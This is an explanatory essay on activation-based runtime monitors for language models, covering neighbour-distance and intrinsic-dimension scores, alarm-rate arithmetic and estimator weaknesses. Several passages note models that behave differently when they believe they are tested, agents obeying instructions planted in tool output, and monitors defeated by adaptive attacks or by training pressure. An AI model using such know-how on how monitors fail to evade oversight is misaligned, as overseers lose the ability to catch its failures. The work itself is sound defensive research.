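# Representation Geometry as a Runtime Monitor for Unreliable Model Behaviour

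## What a monitor of a model's internal activity is meant to catch

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a written question, into an output through a long series of calculations. A runtime monitor is a smaller program that runs alongside the network while people use it and raises an alarm when the output may be unsafe to rely on. Some monitors check only the input and output text. Others check the numbers that the network computes in between, and some of these measure whether the numbers for the current input lie close to those for inputs the network handled well. The hope is that inputs the network will get wrong lie in unusual positions, so that the monitor can detect them before anyone acts on the output.

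Developers have a practical reason to monitor a model's internal activity, because the more reasoning a model does without writing it out, the less its transcripts reveal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Layers, activations and geometry

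A network works in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the numbers in the middle, between the words a language model takes in and the words it produces. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) writes layer ℓ as a function from the input to ℝᵈ, the set of all lists of d numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, d numbers fix a point in a space of d dimensions. In a large language model, d is in the thousands.

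A language model produces one such point at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) takes its points from a single layer in the middle of Google's model, so a prompt of n tokens gives n points. Locating a whole prompt therefore requires choosing a layer and reducing its many points to one, e.g. by averaging them or keeping only the last.

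Similar inputs tend to land on nearby points because this arrangement helps the network do its task. The final layers can separate cats from cars with simple arithmetic only if earlier layers have already placed pictures of cats close together and far from pictures of cars. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) measures this grouping in image classifiers. It finds each picture's k nearest neighbours at a given layer, calculates the fraction that belong to the picture's own class, and averages that fraction over all pictures. An average of 1 means that every neighbour shares the picture's class. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies the same measure to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

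Language models learn mostly from text without class labels, but their internal representations also form ordered shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this order to how often words occur together. How often two months appear near each other in text depends on how many months lie between them. The paper proves that this regularity places the months on a closed loop in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrences. Years, which do not repeat in a cycle, fall on a curved line. Both shapes also appear inside large language models. The loop can survive even when every sentence that mentions two months together is removed, because many other words also vary with the time of year. Since nearness reflects how people use words, a monitor cannot treat it as a guarantee that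 the network answers correctly about near neighbours.

Representation geometry means the distances between these points, their densities, the shapes they form and the number of dimensions they fill. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the number of dimensions that the data around one point appear to fill, judged by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it. A neighbourhood statistic is any score computed from an input's nearest stored activations, such as the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Both measures need a reference set of stored activations from trusted inputs.

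### Score, threshold and action

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a runtime monitor as a component that identifies and rejects unsafe predictions during use. The monitor needs a score, which condenses the activations for one input into a single number, and a threshold above which the score counts as too high. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system may block the answer, defer to a person or a stronger model, or let the answer through and log it for later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes detection as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review.

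Early monitors of this kind compared new activations with ones recorded earlier. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training data through a trained network and stored the resulting activation patterns. Their monitor warned when a new input produced a pattern unlike any of these. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019) either passes on the network's classification or replaces it with "do not know".

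AI companies have mostly deployed a different tool, the probe, which is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from activations. Kramár and colleagues describe a system that accepts inputs with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to a larger language model. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini to catch misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's production filter, which also starts with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic that starts with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

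These deployments show that companies can read activations at scale. They do not show that geometry works as a warning sign, because a probe needs labelled examples of the failure it looks for, while a neighbourhood statistic needs only examples of correct behaviour. The geometric approach is attractive because, if it worked, it could detect failures of which nobody has yet collected examples.

A monitor assesses a model on one input at a time, when nobody has the answer to hand. Tests before release instead use a fixed collection of inputs, usually with known answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call the usual tests behavioural snapshots, and note that two models can behave identically in them even if one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. Models may also treat tests differently from real use. Anthropic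 used a tool that translates activations into text and found signs that Claude believed it was in a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The tool sometimes invents details, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

### Kinds of unreliable behaviour

The simplest failure to catch is a plain error, as when an image classifier studied by Guérin and colleagues labels an ordinary picture of a frog as a ship.

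Misgeneralization is behaviour that looks competent but follows a rule that fitted the training data and is wrong for the new input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged every obstacle and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) restricts the term to models that have the capabilities the intended task requires, so failures caused by a lack of capability don't count. Language models can misgeneralize too. When Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", it answered "France", apparently because the nonsense has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". The coin example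 looks especially hard for a geometric monitor to catch, because the altered levels resemble the training levels in almost every respect.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and treat it as a special case of error. They asked a language model for the birthday of one of the researchers, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their analysis also suggests why hallucination is common. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model after its first stage of training to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. These questions are ordinary, and the model gets them wrong because it failed to learn the answers.

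Harmful compliance with a hostile prompt is a different kind of failure. For example, a model that normally refuses to help with break-ins writes working attack code for a user who has disguised the request. The model fails by supplying the code, even though the code may be excellent. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in this area closely resemble common and valuable questions about defending computers. I see no obvious reason for the frog, the coin, the birthday and the disguised request to disturb the geometry in the same way, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

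### How good is good enough

Researchers usually summarize a monitor by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a bad case and S⁻ that of a good one. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, the bad case wins three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

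An operator, however, has to pick one threshold, and the AUROC summarises performance across all of them. A more practical figure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when it may flag only a set share of good ones, often 1%. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

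The two measures can give very different results. If every bad case scores above 92% of the good ones and below the remaining 8%, the AUROC is a high 0.92, yet any threshold that flags only 5% of good cases misses every bad one. Gao reports a similar result for one monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey planted instructions it had just read in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Gao had set a minimum of 40 bad cases in advance, so the zero is better treated as a warning than as a reliable estimate of the detection rate.

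The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per task. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

When bad requests are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 bad requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad requests, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. For even half of its alarms to be correct in the original traffic, at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

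Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be correct depends on what the system does with them. Blocking every flagged request would turn away eleven harmless requests for each harmful one. Sending flagged requests to a second, more careful check would mean examining about 1% of the traffic, which may be practical. Kramár and colleagues used a probe and referred about 8% of cases to a larger model, which gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the larger model alone.

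### The claim in five premises

The claim that representation geometry can support such a monitor rests on five premises, and each can fail separately.

1. **Failing inputs leave a geometric trace.** The activations on a failing input must differ in arrangement from those on a successful one. Gao notes a limit here: a network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the full input lacks. At best they make the information easier to extract.

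2. **The trace can be measured for one input in time to act.** A thousand failing inputs may differ from a thousand good ones on average while no single input stands out. Speed matters as well. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built scores every token and reduces the model's output rate by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although it occupies an extra processor. A neighbourhood statistic must also search a reference set, a cost their figure does not cover.

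3. **It marks failure and not mere novelty, topic or length.** *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. If all the bad examples in an experiment concern hacking and all the good ones concern cookery, a score that merely detects talk of hacking will look superb.

4. **One threshold holds across the situations met in use.** Gao set thresholds to allow 10% false alarms, and on new test cases two monitors produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Kramár and colleagues found that probes which had learned from short prompts did poorly on long ones. Even in stable conditions a strict threshold takes data to establish: by Gao's formula, certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence needs at least 59 independent good cases, and a 1% limit needs 299.

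5. **The trace persists under optimization pressure.** Optimization pressure is any search over inputs, data or weights that favours low monitor scores, whether or not anyone intends it. An attacker can apply it, and so can a training process that rewards a model for behaviour the monitor happens not to flag. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, i.e. attacks designed with knowledge of the monitor.

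Premises 1 to 4 concern inputs that nobody has tuned against the monitor. These can include hostile prompts, if their authors were trying only to get past the model's refusals. A monitor can satisfy all four premises and still fail the fifth, because a score that separates good inputs from bad ones in today's traffic may stop doing so once someone has a reason to produce a bad input that scores low.

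## Measuring local dimension and neighbourhood distance

Premise 2 requires a number that a monitor can compute from one input's activations while the user waits. Most candidate scores start from the distances between the new activation and the stored activations in the reference set, sorted from nearest to farthest. Here r₁ is the distance to the nearest stored point, r₂ the distance to the next, and rₖ the distance to the k-th. A score can depend on how large these distances are or on how fast they grow from one neighbour to the next, and local intrinsic dimensionality depends only on the growth.

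### From volume growth to dimension

Suppose points lie evenly scattered over a flat sheet. Doubling the radius of a circle gives it four times the area, so it holds about four times as many points. If the points fill a room, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many. In m dimensions the count within radius r grows as rᵐ, and running this backwards recovers the dimension from two counts. If a ball of radius a holds Nₐ points and a larger ball of radius b holds N_b, then

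m = ln(N_b / Nₐ) / ln(b / a).

If 10 points lie within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, then m = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The calculation doesn't use the number of coordinates, so a sheet crumpled in a 4,096-dimensional space still gives 2, as long as the balls are small compared with the folds.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, state the formal definition that most work on neural networks uses. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the input. Widen the radius by a small fraction ε, compare the two probabilities as above, and let ε shrink to zero:

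LID(r) = lim ln[F((1+ε)r) / F(r)] / ln(1+ε) = r·F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the slope of F. The result is the percentage by which the expected count rises when the radius grows by 1%. If F(r) = c·rᵐ, it equals r·c·m·rᵐ⁻¹ / (c·rᵐ) = m. The constant c, which carries the density of the points, cancels. The LID of the input itself is the limit of LID(r) as r goes to zero, and for real data it need not be a whole number.

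### Estimating dimension from a few neighbours

Nobody knows F for a real network, so an estimator has to work from the k nearest distances. Assume that the count grows as rᵐ all the way out to rₖ. A point known to lie within rₖ then has probability (r/rₖ)ᵐ of lying within r, and it follows that the quantity −ln(rᵢ/rₖ) averages 1/m. Taking the average over the neighbours and inverting it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

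LID ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹, summing over i = 1, …, k.

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived the estimator by treating the neighbours as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently at a constant density around the input. They leave out the last term of the sum, which is always zero, and divide by k−1, or by k−2 to remove a bias. The choice of divisor makes a considerable difference with five neighbours but very little with hundreds. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) uses the maximum-likelihood estimator for language models because it gives a value for each point, whereas many other estimators describe a whole dataset.

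*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces TwoNN, which estimates dimension using only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the probability that μ is at most x is 1 − x⁻ᵈ, where d is the dimension, and does not depend on the density. The procedure computes μ for every point, sorts the values, and plots −ln(1 − share of points with a ratio up to μ) against ln μ. It then fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of d. Facco and colleagues discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few extreme values can tilt the line. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all points included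 and 22.16 after trimming.

A single input supplies only one ratio, which gives a very imprecise estimate of dimension. If the true dimension is 10 and every assumption holds, the estimate 1/ln μ falls outside the range from 4.3 to 95 one time in five. *Less is More* (Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by collecting the 128 nearest neighbours of a token's activation and running TwoNN on them. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) presents Gride, an estimator that uses the ratio of distances to farther neighbours, e.g. the fourth and the second, and is more robust to measurement noise than TwoNN.

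### Distance, relative density and spread

The k-th neighbour distance is just rₖ, and it is large when few reference points lie near the input. It also depends on more than density. For a reference set of n points, Levina and Bickel start from the approximation

k/n ≈ f(x) · V(m) · rₖᵐ,

where f(x) is the density at the input and V(m) is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. Density, dimension and the size of the reference set all affect rₖ, so a threshold on it lapses as soon as someone adds reference points. On the other hand rₖ does not change if the nearer neighbours move about inside the ball, and it takes no account of how spread out that part of the space usually is.

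The local outlier factor corrects for differences in spread. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) motivates it with 502 points on a plane: a loose cluster of 400, a tight cluster of 100, one point far from both, and one stray just outside the tight cluster. If the loose points lie farther from one another than the stray lies from the tight cluster, no single distance threshold can flag the stray without also flagging points in the loose cluster. The local outlier factor instead compares each point with its own neighbours, in four steps.

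1. Find the k nearest neighbours of the point p, and the k-th neighbour distance of each neighbour o.
2. Take the reachability distance from p to o, which is the ordinary distance or o's own k-th neighbour distance, whichever is larger. This damps chance variation among points that lie very close together.
3. Average the reachability distances over p's neighbours and invert the average, which gives p's local density.
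4. Divide each neighbour's local density by p's and average the results.

A point deep inside a cluster scores close to 1, however loose the cluster. If the average reachability distance is 0.3 for a stray point and 0.1 for each of its neighbours, the stray point scores 3. Because the factor corrects for local density, a point in a uniformly sparse region also scores about 1, and a monitor that relies on the factor alone will not flag it. The local density also becomes infinite when the data contain k or more exact copies of a point, which could easily happen with prompts that software generates from a template.

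The usual baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, involves no neighbours at all. It reduces the reference set to its mean x̄ and its covariance matrix S, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction and how the coordinates vary together:

D(x) = √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄) ].

In effect, D measures distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, and the two vary independently, then a point one unit from the mean has a D of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second.

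A single mean and covariance matrix S describe an oval cloud well but most other shapes badly. For example, Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a loop. The mean lies at the centre of the loop, so an activation there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no month is near it. With a classifier, one can use a separate mean for each class, but a language model's prompts don't come with classes. Breunig and colleagues objected more generally to fitting standard distributions, because in many applications nobody knows the true one. With 4,096 coordinates, S also has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse unless the reference set holds at least 4,097 points or the user adds a correction.

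### Equal distances, different dimensions

If input A has five neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and input B has five at 0.736, 0.760, 0.785, 0.801 and 0.818, the mean distance is 0.78 for both. A monitor that uses the mean distance to five neighbours therefore cannot distinguish A from B.

For A, dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −0.693, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0. These add up to −1.378 and average −0.276, so the estimate is 1/0.276, or about 3.6. For B, the logarithms are −0.106, −0.074, −0.041, −0.021 and 0, which average −0.048, so the estimate is about 21. Dividing the sums by k−1 instead of k would give estimates of 2.9 for A and 17 for B, and dividing by k−2 would give 2.2 and 12.

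B's estimate is high because its neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so most points that fill such a space lie near the edge of any neighbourhood. A has one neighbour at half the radius, which would be rare in 21 dimensions. A's k-th neighbour distance is larger, at 1.0 compared with 0.818 for B, so a monitor that flags large distances would rank A as more unusual, while one that flags high dimension would rank B as more unusual.

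Ma and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a normal point and an attacked one. Each has 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, the same mean distance of 0.19 and the same density by a third measure, but their LID estimates are 1.53 and 4.36 respectively. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can alter every coordinate of an image, which tends to push it slightly off the lower-dimensional surface where ordinary images lie. A later section covers how well this works as a detector.

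The two signals are different but not independent. Multiplying all of A's distances by ten leaves its LID estimate at 3.6, since the formula uses only their ratios. Adding 1 to each distance raises the estimate to 8.2, because the ratios move closer to one. An input far from all the reference points can get a high estimate for the same reason. For example, if the reference points and the new input all lie on one straight line, and the input's five nearest neighbours are 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 away, the estimate is 51 even though the data are one-dimensional. This can happen because LID is defined at radii close to zero, while the estimator can only use radii where there are neighbours. A high LID score may therefore mean that the input lies among points spread in many directions, or that it lies a long way from all of them. A monitor should also record rₖ to help distinguish the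 two cases.

### Three quantities called dimension

Researchers use "dimension" for different kinds of measurement. One kind treats each whole input as a point whose neighbours are other inputs. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, represent each text excerpt by the activation of its final token and estimate the dimension around it using a separate set of 15,000 reference excerpts. A monitor with a reference set would compute this input-level dimension.

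Prompt-level dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the point cloud formed by the token representations of one prompt. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) estimate it at each layer from 1,024 tokens of a text. The tokens serve as one another's neighbours, so a monitor only needs to store a threshold or a trained classifier.

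Dataset-level dimension summarises a whole collection, or one class within it. Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the lighting and two angles of the head varied. The participation ratio, another dataset-level measure, expresses how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and equals 10 if ten directions share the variance equally. A dataset-level figure cannot flag a single input, but it might show that this month's traffic differs from last month's. Ruppik and colleagues' measure falls between two of these senses, because they compute a value for each token relative to tokens from many texts and then report the mean over a corpus.

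Confusing the dimension of a prompt's token cloud with that of a dataset of final tokens leads to mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues put typical values at around 10 for the first and around 40 for the second. When they shuffled the tokens of their texts, which destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary, the prompt-level dimension rose. Earlier work had found that shuffling lowers the dataset-level dimension. Their explanation is that tokens in a coherent text share a subject, which keeps their cloud compact, while the final tokens of many unrelated texts have little in common to begin with. So a finding about how incoherent input changes one dimension may be reversed for the other.

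Measuring prompt-level dimension also requires long prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues consider about 500 tokens necessary for a reliable estimate. When they used the layer-by-layer values to detect malicious prompts, accuracy on one collection was 79% for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens and 97% for prompts of 500 to 600. A question about someone's birthday has perhaps a dozen tokens, so this method is almost useless for detecting the birthday errors that Kalai and colleagues studied.

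### How far one estimate can be off

The random error of an input-level estimate depends on the number of neighbours, k. Levina and Bickel found that, under ideal conditions, the variance is about m²/(k−3), where m is the true dimension. The standard deviation is 71% of m with 5 neighbours, 24% with 20, 10% with 100 and 3% with 1,000. The gap between 3.6 and 21 is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because each estimate used only five neighbours. If A and B had the same true dimension, chance would produce a ratio that large about one time in 40.

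This error causes a monitor to miss failures. Suppose that every good input has a true dimension of 20, every bad one has a true dimension of 30, and the threshold may flag 1% of good inputs. Under the same ideal conditions, a monitor that uses 20 neighbours catches about 22% of the bad inputs, and one that uses 100 neighbours catches about 95%. The true dimensions are the same in both cases, and premise 1 holds perfectly. In practice, good inputs also vary in true dimension, which makes the task harder.

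Taking more neighbours can also distort the estimate, because the farther ones may belong to a different part of the space. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes this trade-off in choosing k, the number of neighbours. With a small k, the estimate follows the true local shape but varies a lot, while with a large k it is steadier but biased by the global structure. Binnie, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, tested estimators on 2,500 points from six-dimensional shapes and found that the maximum-likelihood estimate did best at small k. They also point out that k limits how high a dimension some other estimators can return. One that counts how many points a doubled radius takes in can never return more than log₂(k + 1/(k+1)), which is 4.3 for 20 neighbours.

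In high dimensions, even a small k may not keep the neighbourhood small. If n points are spread evenly through an m-dimensional ball, the k nearest to the centre extend out to (k/n)^(1/m) of its radius. With k = 20 and n = 50,000, that is 2% of the radius in two dimensions and 68% in twenty. Halving that distance in twenty dimensions, with k unchanged, requires about a million (2²⁰) times as many reference points. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that the sample for TwoNN also has to grow exponentially with the dimension. With too few points the estimates come out low, so the paper treats them as lower bounds.

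Domenichelli and colleagues faced these pressures when choosing a neighbourhood size. They tried a range of settings and chose 1,000 neighbours from a reference set of 15,000 excerpts, mainly to get stable values. Their main estimator uses the angles between neighbours instead of their distances. When the reference set grew from 12,000 to 15,000 excerpts, its median changed by 0.03% with 50 neighbours and by 2.54% with 1,000. The excerpts kept much the same ranking across five different reference sets, which is encouraging because a monitor mostly depends on the ranking. But the neighbourhood includes one in fifteen reference excerpts, and Domenichelli and colleagues caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. In their test on artificial data with a true dimension of 100, the maximum-likelihood estimate was much too low.

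Noise can also make dimension estimates too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 slightly noisy points from spheres of known dimension, placed in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a true dimension of 1, and the study set aside all its dimension measurements as unreliable. The distances to a point's two nearest neighbours may be smaller than the noise, in which case they mostly reflect the noise rather than the underlying shape. Facco and colleagues saw this effect in a flat plane with faint noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates because the neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter.

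Points that are too evenly spaced also distort the estimates. *IdEst* (2026) places up to 200 points at equal intervals along a coiled one-dimensional curve. The maximum-likelihood estimate fails to recover the correct dimension, and the TwoNN estimate grows towards infinity because each point's first and second neighbours are almost equally distant, so the ratio of those distances approaches one. Sampling error also affects dataset-level measures. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased in small samples and proposes a correction that gives consistent values across sample sizes.

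### Whether the estimate measures dimension at all

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Almost every layer of a typical network is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a function cannot raise the true local dimension of the data, just as it cannot turn a line into a sheet. The true dimension must therefore stay level or fall from each layer to the next. Yet many studies find that the estimates rise through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer also found a rise in three language models, using 10,000 prompts. The estimates are therefore wrong as measurements of the true dimension, and their error varies between layers, so comparing layers does not cancel it out.

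The contradiction is stronger for language models. A vocabulary contains finitely many tokens, so the possible prompts can be listed one by one, and so can their activations. A set of separate, listable points has dimension zero. Taken literally, the definition of LID therefore gives a limit of zero for every prompt. An estimator's output describes how the points are spaced at the distance where the neighbours lie.

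Schulte and Rügamer traced the early rise to that spacing. From layer to layer, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as the distances to the 32nd and 64th. This pushes the ratios towards one, just as adding 1 to A's distances did. The number of coordinates cannot explain the rise, because it was 4,096 at every layer of these models. The estimates followed almost the same curve as a measure of how evenly the variance spreads across directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them as an indication of that evenness.

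This bias is more of a problem for calling the score a dimension than for using it in a monitor. A monitor only needs a score that is higher for failing inputs than for good ones, so a biased score will do if the bias is the same for both. But the bias may change when the set-up changes. Levina and Bickel considered correcting it with artificial data of known dimension and concluded that this does not solve the problem, because the bias depends on how the data are distributed and every sample size would need its own correction. A threshold therefore applies only to one combination of estimator, k, layer, distance measure and reference set, and an operator who changes any of them has to set it again.

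### Choosing a layer and a distance

The score depends on different features of the text in different layers. Domenichelli and colleagues tried to predict the dimension of each of 2,000 excerpts from 46 simple features, such as length, word frequency and the share of nouns. In an early layer of all three models they studied, the number of tokens was the best predictor. In a middle layer, the features together accounted for 44% to 55% of the variation in dimension. Dimension tended to be low for texts with many common nouns and long words, and high for texts with many pronouns and explicit subjects.

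A monitor that flags high values in a middle layer would therefore tend to flag chatty stories more than technical prose, even if the model handled both equally well. This is a problem for premise 3 and a reason to compare an input with reference texts of similar length and style. The same experiment confirms that estimates from small neighbourhoods are noisy. In a middle layer of the model Pythia, the features accounted for 6% of the variation in the maximum-likelihood estimate with 10 neighbours and 25% with 500.

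The last layer needs separate treatment. Schulte and Rügamer left it out of most of their comparisons because the language models apply an extra rescaling there, which drastically changes the activations.

Most of these studies use straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which a few coordinates with large values can dominate. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two activations from the origin. If one activation is exactly three times another, their cosine distance is zero, while their straight-line distance is twice the length of the shorter one. The better choice depends on whether length matters for the failure being monitored. Schulte and Rügamer found that activations grow longer through the hidden layers, and that the average cosine similarity between prompts, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0.2 in two of their models and about 0.8 in the third. A cosine threshold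 that suits one model could therefore be useless for another.

### Memory, search and small batches

A monitor needs the neighbours of only one new point at a time, so searching a reference set of 60,000 tokens means computing 60,000 distances. Several papers say neighbour search takes too much computation, but they describe larger searches. Ma and colleagues call it potentially prohibitive over a full training set, and Ruppik and colleagues call it infeasible over the millions of token activations in a corpus. Ruppik and colleagues also wanted the neighbours of every point, which involves about 1.8 billion pairs even among the 60,000 tokens they kept.

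Comparing a new activation with a small reference set takes little computation. With 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each, 15,000 reference activations from one layer take up about 120 megabytes, and comparing a new activation with all of them takes about 61 million multiplications. A language model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token, so one search per prompt adds less than 1% of the work for a single token. A million reference activations would take up 8 gigabytes, and one search would take more than half as much computation as processing a token. That is tolerable once per prompt but heavy for every token. These figures count operations, and actual delays also depend on how fast the hardware can move the stored numbers. Index structures that skip most of the comparisons can help, but Ma and colleagues note that they stop being efficient for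 high-dimensional data.

Ma and colleagues reduced the computation by using minibatches (small random samples). They estimated LID from the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours within a batch of 100 normal images, so the neighbourhood covered a fifth or more of the sample. They acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on samples this small. To compensate, they computed LID at every layer and trained a classifier on the values, using examples of attacked images. The classifier makes up for much of the noise but, like a probe, it needs labelled failures. Batches of 1,000 improved detection further. Random batches can also make a monitor inconsistent, passing an input on one occasion and flagging the same input on the next merely because the batch was different.

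In *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations*, Houle, Oria and Xu address the poor locality of small batches by keeping each point's distances to members of earlier batches and choosing its nearest neighbours from this larger pool. In their tests, the resulting averages were closer to the full-dataset values than single-batch averages were. The method is meant for networks in training, where each update shifts the activations and old distances gradually become outdated. A deployed model's weights stay fixed between releases, so its operator can compute a large reference set once and keep it.

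A new release of the model makes that reference set obsolete. When Ruppik and colleagues trained a language model further on a collection of dialogues, the local dimensions of held-out dialogues from the same collection fell by 1.19 standard deviations on average, while those of Wikipedia and Reddit text changed by only about 0.1. After such an update, the old threshold could still be about right for encyclopaedia articles but badly off for the conversations the update was meant to improve. Recomputing the reference set takes comparatively little compute, since 15,000 excerpts of at most 100 tokens amount to no more than 1.5 million tokens. Choosing a new threshold also requires new inputs that someone has confirmed the updated model handles correctly.

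## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers are different targets

Premise 3 requires a score to indicate failure, not just novelty. Neighbour distances and local dimension measure how unusual an input is to the network, but an operator needs to know whether the answer is right. These differ because real models get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right.

### A classifier that learned "grass"

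Suppose that a classifier sorts farm photographs into cows and sheep. In the training photographs nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every sheep on bare rock. Grass is easier to recognise than the shape of an animal, so the classifier learns to answer "cow" when there is grass in the picture and "sheep" when there is none. It does well on test photographs from the same farms, where the rule works. Four new photographs then give the four possible combinations of familiarity and correctness:

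| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks familiar** | Cow in a meadow, labelled "cow" | Sheep in a meadow, labelled "cow" |
| **Looks unfamiliar** | Cow on a floodlit football pitch, labelled "cow" | Cow on a beach, labelled "sheep" |

A distance score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows), but a monitor has to separate right answers from wrong ones (the columns). The score works for the cow on the beach, which looks strange and gets the wrong label. It raises a false alarm for the cow on the football pitch, because the stands and floodlights are new but the grass still leads to the right answer. The score misses the sheep in the meadow, whose activation may lie among those of thousands of cows in meadows, with a short distance to the k-th neighbour and a local outlier factor close to 1. The classifier would probably be confident as well, since the picture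 contains the grass it relies on.

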